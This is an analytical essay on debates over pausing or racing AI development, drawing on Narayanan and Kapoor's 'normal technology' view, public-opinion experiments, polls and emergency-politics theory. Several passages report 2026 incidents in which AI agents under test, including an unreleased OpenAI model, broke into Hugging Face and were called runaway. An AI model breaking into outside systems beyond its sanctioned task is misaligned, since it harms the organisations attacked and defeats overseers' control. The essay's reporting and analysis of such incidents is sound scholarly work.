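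In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote from July 2026, Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power without changing anything else, which did not work well. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. This took 40 years. He thinks the same process has hardly begun for AI, even in software engineering.

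Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing does not catch. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the disease.

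They also argue that headline figures exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. At that rate, they would have to use it for 40% of their working hours to raise overall productivity by 10%. This calculation illustrates the gap between access and effect. It is not a forecast, because better models would raise the 25% and use has grown since 2024.

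On this account, there is no date at which everything changes. Narayanan rejects a race to AGI because he thinks no single technical milestone would release AI's economic benefits, which depend on how well a country puts the technology to use. His argument counts against racing to AGI, but not against competing to spread American chips and models. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called imminent AGI a distraction, wanted to win that competition quickly. Doubts about AGI are common among accelerationists too, and do not stop them from wanting to move fast.

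### Resilience and its own deadline

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that its economic effects had been normal so far, since growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he thought the risks were abnormal because new abilities surprise even the developers, and that this could justify restricting what companies release.

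Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal democratic procedure through emergency powers and executive orders. They want stronger reasons for such measures but do not rule them out.

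These critics prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks, wherever they come from. This includes paying people who find security flaws, testing the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological weapons. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Governments left these tools freely available, and defenders came to rely on them.

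These critics call restrictions brittle. Making nuclear weapons requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. A policy that relies on keeping models scarce could suddenly fail if someone finds a cheaper training method. Scher and colleagues would answer that advanced chips are a bottleneck too. That is true for training frontier models, but chip controls do little to stop people from copying a model once it has been released.

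A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. The argument therefore gives little support to the ten-year bar on state AI laws, which would have covered many such laws.

Building resilience also has a deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that an attacker does not need to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. They write that if restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, building defences is "the urgent priority". They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to take extraordinary measures later. This is a closing-window argument in which *T* is the arrival of cheap and dangerous AI. It differs from the others mainly in *C*, because better-protected hospitals would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.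 Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the American government is bad at this kind of patient, coordinated work.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

AI has improved much faster in tests than in ordinary use. By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. The same article says that the writer's bank still has no chatbot able to sort out a funds transfer, and that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly.

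Narayanan's research offers one explanation. He and his colleagues tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks can take over those tasks, but if an agent may fail at any task 30% of the time, somebody has to check all its work. He says many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster and still need engineers.

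This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to, because their opponents mostly did not predict anything different for 2026. People who fear recursive self-improvement expect the large changes to come after AI can do its own research, so they could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the present economy and still disagree about 2030. A bank's chatbot is little evidence of when AI will be able to do that research.

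Evidence from inside the laboratories is more relevant, but disputed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptics' reasons for doubting that an intelligence explosion is near: AI automates only short pieces of research, further progress requires ever more computing power and money, and ideas are probably getting harder to find. However, METR examined Anthropic's unpublished data and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, though outsiders can't check this estimate.

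When Anthropic published a chart in September 2026 showing how much of its research AI now led, Narayanan replied that it did not imply an intelligence explosion or superintelligence. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely, and this would limit the speed of research. He had helped run experiments in which AI agents received a few thousand dollars and a question from an unpublished paper, and researchers who had spent months on that question judged the results. The agents lacked creativity and judgement, though he acknowledged that they might soon improve.

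His position is more conditional than the word "normal" suggests. He told his audience in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor wrote that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong. By September 2026 he thought regulating self-improvement without human oversight would be better than limiting computing power. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is also aimed at such self-improvement, although the two men disagree about how soon the danger might arrive.

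The intrusions of 2026 are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They had written in the guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that keeping control of AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a network is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. Both points are reasonable, but if testing counts as deployment, the speed of development matters more than they suggested, and regulators can't wait until a product goes on sale.

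Some people suspected hype even then. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Willison (2026) shared a commentary whose title raised the possibility that the attack was "a very bad marketing stunt". METR's independent investigation makes a stunt very unlikely. But Willison also passed on a good reason not to overrate the agents. Hugging Face runs code and models from strangers, which gives attackers unusually many ways in. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) dismissed the AI employees' letter as a revival of "2023-vintage fears". The fear was old, but by then an incident supported part of it.

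### What pause advocates reply

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype in its 2023 FAQ by arguing that existing systems were already fairly general, that several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and that no known law of nature ruled it out. It admitted that AGI might not arrive sooner than most people had thought, but said the consequences would be profound if it did. This argument again relies on the inequality *pL* > *C*, with a modest *p* and a very large *L*. It is a fair reply to anyone who calls the danger imaginary, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's view that drastic restrictions would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

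Campaigners also treat warnings from inside the industry as evidence. After Alexandr Wang's post about superintelligence, Representative Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn people, Common Dreams reported. Someone who accepts the idea of criti-hype would call Wang's post advertising. But a claim that helps a seller can still be true, as when smoke alarm companies warn about fires. The seller's interest is a reason to look for other sources, such as METR or Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested.

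People can explain away the sceptics' beliefs just as easily. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's writer, would like it to be true. That may be true, but like Wang's salary, it isn't relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

Someone can also think that some warnings were exaggerated and that the danger is real. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which helped cause a backlash. By September 2026, he was calling for slower development himself.

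The two camps agree on more policy than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures people support whether or not they think AI is a normal technology. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were still waiting for the federal government to act on any of these measures.

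## Experiments on how fear and race messages affect public opinion

Campaigners on both sides hope that urgent messages will change people's minds, and critics worry that they will. Researchers have tested whether they do with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large, a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the messages.

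### An arms race with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019, years before ChatGPT. Everyone in their experiment first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages, which *Appendix B* of the report gives in full:

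- The nationalist message reported calls for much more government investment to keep America ahead, and quoted a leaked official memo saying China was "on a path to getting there first".
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about military AI but replaced Musk with Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also thought researchers could create it for the good of the world.

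Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The table gives the percentages who agreed and disagreed. Most of the rest were neutral or didn't know.

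| Message | People | More military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperation: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49 / 14 | 49 / 16 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48 / 17 | 46 / 19 |
| War-risk | 493 | 46 / 20 | 50 / 16 |
| Common-humanity | 492 | 50 / 13 | 51 / 15 |

The war-risk message lowered support for military AI, the only effect Zhang and Dafoe found. Their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% fall, which seems to be the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points, not 27, and the share who disagreed rose by six. The report's *Executive summary* describes the change as a slight decrease.

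Even that effect may be due to chance. With three messages and two statements, there were six comparisons, so the chance of at least one "significant" result would be roughly one in four even if none of the messages worked. The common-humanity message also described the danger in exactly the same words but did not reduce support for military AI. Perhaps Musk was more alarming than Hawking, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations from chance.

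The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI and may have slightly reduced it. The control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe tested what an argument for winning adds once people have heard that there is a race, not whether hearing about a race has an effect. None of their messages gave a date by which America had to act.

### Extinction and present harms

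Critics of the pause letter complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, recruited through an online panel and balanced by gender and political ideology.

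One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the changes were small. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

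The results on present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. Critics would predict this effect, and it only just missed significance after the correction. But in the third and largest experiment, readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. That conclusion is fair, though the article's title somewhat overstates the results.

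In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. This makes it less plausible that a few alarming headlines could make people stop thinking about bias and misinformation.

However, ratings are an imperfect test of distraction, because a person can give every danger a ten, while a legislature has to divide a limited number of hearing days among them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether extinction stories affect funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks and decide whether to sign a petition for responsible AI. These tasks are closer to real choices, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

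### Support for developing AI

Messages about AI's dangers can also slightly reduce support for developing it. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI. Support was 59% among those who read one hopeful sentence, and 55% among those who read one sentence saying that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

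Longer messages had larger effects in an American experiment from May 2024. Researchers gave one group a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as better diagnosis and personalised teaching, and another group an article of similar length on its risks. The final sample had 829 people in the benefits group, 877 in the risks group and 1,330 in a control group that read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how each article changed average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

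| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI? | no clear effect | +0.31 |

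The risks article had at least twice the effect of the benefits article on the first two questions, and only the risks article affected the last two. This suggests that warnings change opinion more than promises do. The benefits article made people more favorable to AI but did not reduce their support for regulating it, which is relevant to anyone who opposes AI rules because they think delay leads to deaths. The last question closely resembles the pause letter's demand for confidence before development, and the risks article increased agreement with it.

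But the risks article was mostly about surveillance, mistakes, lost jobs and pupils who no longer learn to write, and it gave readers no deadline. It also combined many arguments, so we can't tell which of them had an effect. The researchers removed anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the text. The control group had no article, so it may have kept more impatient people, and the groups may have differed in more than what they read.

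### Does a closer date worry people more?

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment most relevant to deadlines. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) announced its publication in the Journal of Politics. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults about the automation of work and gave them forecasts of human-level AI with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation.

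According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, every forecast made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the 2060 forecast, which was not the one with the closest date, significantly increased their worry about losing jobs. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that most participants did not change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do.

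Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than a claim that everything would change within two years. An early date may also not have been news to respondents. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median respondent already gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. The two effects could also have been nearly the same size, since the later date didn't necessarily worry people more just because only the 2060 effect was significant.

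Other evidence on dates is mixed. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, and randomly varied the period. About 21% agreed when asked about ten years and 22% when asked about fifty. The tests in *Appendix C* show that this difference could easily be due to chance. But Choi found in 2023 that people saw more risk in AI, though no more benefit, when they read that its effects were near.

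These results are not enough to conclude that campaigners should give later dates. The experiments were mostly about work, and people who are unmoved by a forecast about jobs may react differently to Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year". The March 2024 participants had also not yet read about AI agents breaking into companies.

### Urgency to pause and urgency to race

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly compares an urgent case for pausing AI with an urgent case for winning the race. Zhang and Dafoe came closest, but they did not call for a pause in their warning about war or set a deadline in their nationalist message. A proper comparison would need messages of equal length and vividness, from equally trusted speakers, with and without a date. Otherwise, a difference between the two sides might only reflect how well each message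 was written.

Newer research is mostly about other questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, that tested which features people want AI rules to have. In its survey, people who thought AI very risky were also more likely to support regulation. Warnings about AI could therefore increase support for rules, but people who already favour regulation may also be more inclined to see AI as risky.

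There is even less evidence about officials, who are the main audience for much of the lobbying about China. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. The surveys help track opinion over the period when ChatGPT was released, but they did not test messages. Officials hear from lobbyists, staff and voters and may have to defend their votes, so a message that persuades members of an online panel might not persuade a senator, and vice versa.

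### What polls find about the race

Polls show what people say they want, though their answers depend a good deal on the question. Because polls don't compare randomly assigned groups who saw different messages, they can't show how a message affects opinion.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, funded by RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or more. Almost the same shares gave those answers when asked how concerned they were about China becoming the leader. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public shares the White House's view that America must win. But neither question mentioned any downside to winning, which makes it easy to favor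 a U.S. lead.

A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% thought it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. The 43% looks much weaker than RAND's result, but it isn't evidence that enthusiasm fell, because someone who answers 6 or 7 on RAND's scale might well choose "somewhat" on Pew's.

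Pew Research Center also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was and 33% were unsure. Most estimates that experts use put Chinese models some months behind American ones. People who make the race argument usually call for protecting a lead, but few Americans believe they have one. It is unclear whether this makes them more eager to hurry or more inclined to think it is too late to win.

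When pollsters make people choose between safety and speed, most tend to choose safety. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by his polling firm, Change Research. Most wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. In the firm's March 2025 poll, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but most also wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, so a politician could truthfully cite that poll for either side. Swartz's article reports majorities without exact percentages, so it is hard to tell how strong they are.

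Organisations that want caution have sponsored some of the most striking results. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for "a more cautious path", polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and TIME published the findings. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal hardly anyone would oppose.

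Respondents in the same poll also chose between America using its advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and demanding tests, and America building such AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Restraint got 50% and speed got 23%. Restraint had far more support in the question where it meant keeping weapons from terrorists.

The wording matters just as much when China isn't mentioned. An earlier AI Policy Institute poll found 82% in favour of slowing AI down to allow for the risk of a catastrophe, and 8% in favour of speeding it up. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 only 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, while about 30% accepted the current pace, 19% were unsure and 2.5% thought it too slow. The AI Policy Institute's question gave people a reason to slow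 down, whereas the Sentience Institute asked only about the pace. A campaigner could therefore call support for a slowdown overwhelming by citing only the first poll. In both polls, very few people wanted AI to go faster.

Sponsors with other interests have found similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI. AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular in the poll than the belief that America must lead China in technology. This comparison is weaker than Swartz's because people can support all three without showing which they would give up.

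### Changed opinions and careful thought

These changes in opinion don't show that people reasoned badly. Someone who wants more regulation after reading about AI's risks may have panicked, or may have learned something and updated sensibly, and her answer on a seven-point scale would be the same either way. A message could also make people less willing to listen to anyone who disagreed while leaving their opinions unchanged, and these experiments would record no effect.

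To find out, researchers would have to observe how people reach their opinions. They could offer participants an opposing argument after an urgent message and see who chose to read it and who could describe it fairly. They could also ask participants whether Congress should hold hearings before voting. Zhang and Dafoe's results give a small hint about this. People who read the war-risk message were slightly more likely to treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group, though both are close to zero. If the difference is real, the alarming message made people a little more aware of a trade-off, which is the opposite of what critics of fear would expect.

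Experiments on other subjects show more directly how time pressure affects judgement. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge political headlines within a few seconds while remembering a pattern, then judge them again with no time limit. With more time, people believed fewer of the false headlines, and their belief in the true ones hardly changed.

This is good evidence that thinking time improves some political judgements, but it applies only loosely to messages about AI. Those participants had only seconds, whereas someone who reads that superintelligence may arrive in 2028 can think about it for hours. The finding is more relevant to a legislator who has to vote on a thousand-page bill within days, though even a few days leave time to get advice.

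## Whether the two kinds of urgency shorten deliberation equally

Urgent appeals to governments leave little time for debate before a decision, whether the appeal is to pause AI or to build it faster. But the two decisions may leave people with different amounts of time afterwards. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and a legislature has one week to vote. Voting for a six-month pause that works would give the public three and a half years before superintelligence arrives, while voting for a race that brings the date forward by a year would give the public two years.

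The best reason for treating the two kinds of urgency differently is that a hasty decision to pause gives people time to deliberate afterwards. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop immediately so that people could spend the following months writing rules. Pause campaigners can therefore admit that they want a hasty decision and still claim to favour deliberation. A race doesn't provide that time, because each new model arrives before researchers have finished studying the last one.

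Even if a pause gives people more time to deliberate, they may not use it well. During the pause, they could debate whether to build superintelligence, but the thresholds, inspections and penalties would already be in force, so developers and patients would be debating the pause itself only after it bound them.

Supporters of a race can also argue that racing may protect deliberation as well as shorten it. Amodei wanted democracies to lead partly because he feared authoritarian dominance, which might leave no free public debate to protect. Racing could preserve more deliberation than it prevents if a Chinese lead would be decisive and lasting, but that is the most doubtful claim in the argument for beating China.

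### What a hasty pause could cost

A pause gives people time to decide only if it ends once they have decided. Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, observe that emergency powers tend to become normal, and that many of today's international institutions grew out of them. Ordinary politics can also make temporary measures last. In the early 1980s Congress began banning new oil drilling off parts of the American coast through one-year spending laws, and it kept renewing the ban until 2008. The Asilomar halt ended quickly, but the scientists who had to obey it also ran the conference and wanted to get back to work.

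A pause that lasts for decades by inertia is still different from a system that nobody can switch off, because a later legislature could lift the pause. The objection that a pause harms people who are ill is harder to answer. Somebody who dies during the pause can't benefit from a decision to resume, or take part in the debate that the pause was meant to allow. A better-designed pause would not remove this harm, and only a shorter one would reduce it. Campaigners for a pause have to argue that the fall in extinction risk outweighs these deaths, using a comparison like the earlier break-even calculation.

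Enforcement could also damage deliberation. A 2024 report proposing international controls on computing power warned that they could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", according to New Humanist. How serious this is depends on what governments try to control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that making developers report large training runs, as Biden's order did, is normal regulation that drug and aircraft makers already face. They think a system that registered and controlled every model above some level of capability would probably need the public to accept AI as a security threat first.

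A serious race would restrict debate too, because it would need the secrecy Aschenbrenner wanted. Most members of Congress did not know the original Manhattan Project existed.

A pause's effect on established companies depends on what it stops. If governments capped training runs at the size of the largest so far, smaller companies could catch up with the leaders. If they stopped the construction of data centres, the companies that already had the most computing power would keep their advantage. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe and of huge benefits both help the companies, since danger justifies more investment in "safer" systems and the promised benefits win them money and authority. If so, neither kind of urgency is free of commercial interests.

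### Learning by using the technology

Many accelerationists think people can't deliberate well about a technology they have never used. Altman's case for releasing successively stronger models rested partly on this belief. In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty as a dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. A pause would allow more months for debate, but the debate would rely on poorer evidence. The attack on Hugging Face supports both this view and Belrose's similar argument about research.

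A pause would keep people from learning what the next generation of models can do, but it would not stop all learning of this kind. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current AI applications, so hospitals, schools and courts could keep learning what those systems do well and badly. If Narayanan is right that factories took 40 years to learn to use electric power properly, much is left to learn from existing models.

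Learning from a model's use also requires time before the next model, as Anthropic's biological weapons trial showed. The accelerationist argument therefore supports steady releases with long gaps better than it supports a race. It also assumes that people survive their mistakes, which Yudkowsky denies in the case of superintelligence.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 two papers showed that ordinary cost-benefit comparisons can undervalue delay. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers developments that permanently destroy a natural environment. Claude Henry, working on the same problem, found that someone who expects to learn more before choosing again should take a less irreversible position today. This reasoning applies only when the outcome is uncertain, people can't undo the act, and they can learn something by waiting.

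Suppose an irreversible act will gain 100 or lose 60, with equal chances. Acting now is worth 20 on average:

½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = 20.

Now suppose that waiting a year costs 10 and reveals which outcome it will be. People then act only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 10 = 40.

In this example, the expected value is 20 for acting now and 40 for waiting. Economists measure the advantage of waiting in two ways, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. One is the value of what people learn if they wait, which OECD guidance calls the quasi-option value. It is 30 here, because waiting without learning anything would be worth only 10. The other is the net gain from waiting instead of acting at once, which is 20.

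The calculation assumes that people can still act after the wait. If the chance to act survives with probability *s*, waiting is worth 50*s* − 10. At *s* = 50%, waiting is worth 15, which is less than the 20 from acting now. The two options are equal at *s* = 60%, so people should act at once if they are more than 40% likely to lose the option by waiting. Anyone arguing that the window is closing needs to show that the risk is this high, but speakers on either side seldom give a probability.

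Pause campaigners treat building superintelligence as the irreversible act. In their view, a pause has drawbacks, but people can still build it later if the evidence is reassuring. Accelerationists can treat the pause as the irreversible act, because investors may leave, engineers may find other work and a rival may take a lead that nobody can close. For them, the cautious course is to keep building and stop later if the evidence turns bad.

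For the second plan, suppose that people learn just as much in a year if they keep building, and avoid the loss of 10 from a pause. If the news is good, they gain 100. If it is bad, they try to stop, but with probability *q* it is too late and they lose 60. Building while watching is then worth 50 − 30*q*. A pause that is certain to leave the option open is worth 40, so building is better if *q* is below one third. If the possible loss is 600 instead of 60, building is better only if *q* is below one in thirty.

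Much of the dispute is therefore about *s* and *q*. Wolajacy's fear of a long slump in funding implies a low *s*, and Scher and colleagues' warning about secret facilities and the spread of chips implies a high and rising *q*. These are partly factual questions that evidence about investors and chip factories can inform. The size of the loss is harder to settle, and a large enough loss makes even a tiny *q* unacceptable.

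People also disagree about how much they would learn during a pause. If they would learn nothing, pausing is worth only 10 in the example, half as much as acting at once. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds.

The simple rule works best when the choice is all or nothing. Economists have found that it holds less generally when people choose how much of something to do, and pacing AI is such a choice. The numbers above can help two people find out what they disagree about, but a government can't use them to decide how fast AI should advance.

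### Who gets to decide in an emergency

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other researchers in Copenhagen studied how governments come to use extraordinary powers, a process they called securitisation. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), somebody with authority declares that something people value, usually the nation, faces an immediate threat to its existence and that only emergency measures can save it. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience, such as voters, legislators or officials, accepts the claim. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde wrote in 1998 that this takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game". Governments have used terrorism, but not traffic deaths, to justify mass surveillance and war, though traffic kills more people each year.

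The theory describes what both AI campaigns sometimes do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the press, and put the 2023 extinction statement and Aschenbrenner's essay in the same broad category because both describe an existential threat that calls for extraordinary action. The object to be protected is humanity in the statement and the "free world" in Aschenbrenner's essay. The theory does not imply that the threats are false. Some of its critics think the climate crisis is serious enough that governments should treat it as a security emergency.

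Other texts in the study described AI as a risk to manage, which usually leads to precautions within ordinary law. When Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the topics in each document, regulation made up 20.3% of the codes in Biden's 2023 executive order and military matters 1.6%. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, regulation made up 3.3% and military matters 10.7%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. A national security commission was likely to write more about rivals and weapons, so the comparison is limited evidence about the two campaigns, but it does show that officials can take AI's dangers seriously without declaring an emergency.

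Appeals on behalf of a nation may also succeed more easily than appeals on behalf of humanity. Buzan and Wæver suggested that this is because humanity, unlike a nation, has no visible rival. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the political scientist Nathan Sears blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of earlier attempts to treat global dangers as threats to everyone's security. If that is right, the case for racing is more likely to lead to emergency powers than an equally urgent case for a pause.

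President Trump's response to the pacing campaign fits this. But audiences also reject claims about the race with China, as the Senate did when it removed the bar on state AI laws. One reason, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests, is that abstract talk of threats persuades people less when it conflicts with what they see in their own work. A bank clerk whose chatbot can't trace a missing payment may doubt both superintelligence and the need to build it before China does.

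Once an audience accepts that there is an emergency, power tends to move away from legislatures. The political theorist Jonathan White described this shift in *Politics of Last Resort* (2019), a book about the European Union. According to Hogan's summary of White's account in *Confronting Emergency Politics* (2022), during the euro crisis officials from the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the European Commission worked largely outside the Union's usual legal framework and recommended severe spending cuts in five countries. Unelected investors and rating agencies helped to define the problem and the acceptable remedies. White wrote that when influence depends on acting quickly, "the virtues of debate, scrutiny, and deliberation fall away".

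It was also hard to hold anyone responsible, because each of these bodies could say that others had forced it to act. AI companies that all blame their rivals for the pace of development create much the same problem. Voters could lose influence either way, because a pause would give more power to experts who judge whether AI is safe, and a race would give more to security officials and AI companies.

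The euro crisis is evidence against expecting people to deliberate properly after a hasty decision. Greek voters rejected further cuts in a referendum, but their government gave way to European pressure and accepted them. In September 2020 the EU's economy commissioner called austerity in Ireland a mistake, and Hogan notes that the remark drew almost no reaction. By then most of the damage was years old, and no rule required anyone to reconsider the policy. A temporary AI pause might do better if legislators had to reconsider it when it expired.

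Emergency claims can also bring more people into politics. *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) uses the example of ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists who protested in the 1980s because the American government was neglecting an epidemic that was killing them and their friends. They had no official power to declare an emergency, but their urgency made others pay attention to people whom officials had ignored. Patients who want faster medical AI could make a similar claim, and so could people who fear dying because of reckless development. Whether such claims shorten deliberation depends largely on whether the people making them are asking to be heard or asking others to stop debating.

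### Rules written before the emergency

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry thinks the choice between thinking and acting is false. *Thinking in an Emergency* (Hadfield, 2011), a review of Scarry's book of the same name, explains that people can do much of their thinking beforehand and store it in laws, procedures and trained habits. Someone who has learned to restart a heart doesn't need to deliberate when a stranger collapses. Honig describes another of Scarry's examples, communities in Saskatchewan whose mutual aid contracts set out who should bring which tools to a fire or flood. Scarry also defends the rule that Congress must approve a war, and thinks its purpose is to cause delay.

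People know what to practise for floods and heart attacks because these have happened many times, but nobody has that experience with superintelligence. A law can still settle who decides, and who may overrule them, without predicting the danger exactly. Astrid Séville, writing with Heupel and colleagues, gives the example of Germany in the Covid-19 pandemic, where the constitution still worked even though the virus was new. Governments restricted people's rights under an infection law, and courts checked whether the restrictions were proportionate and sometimes ruled against them.

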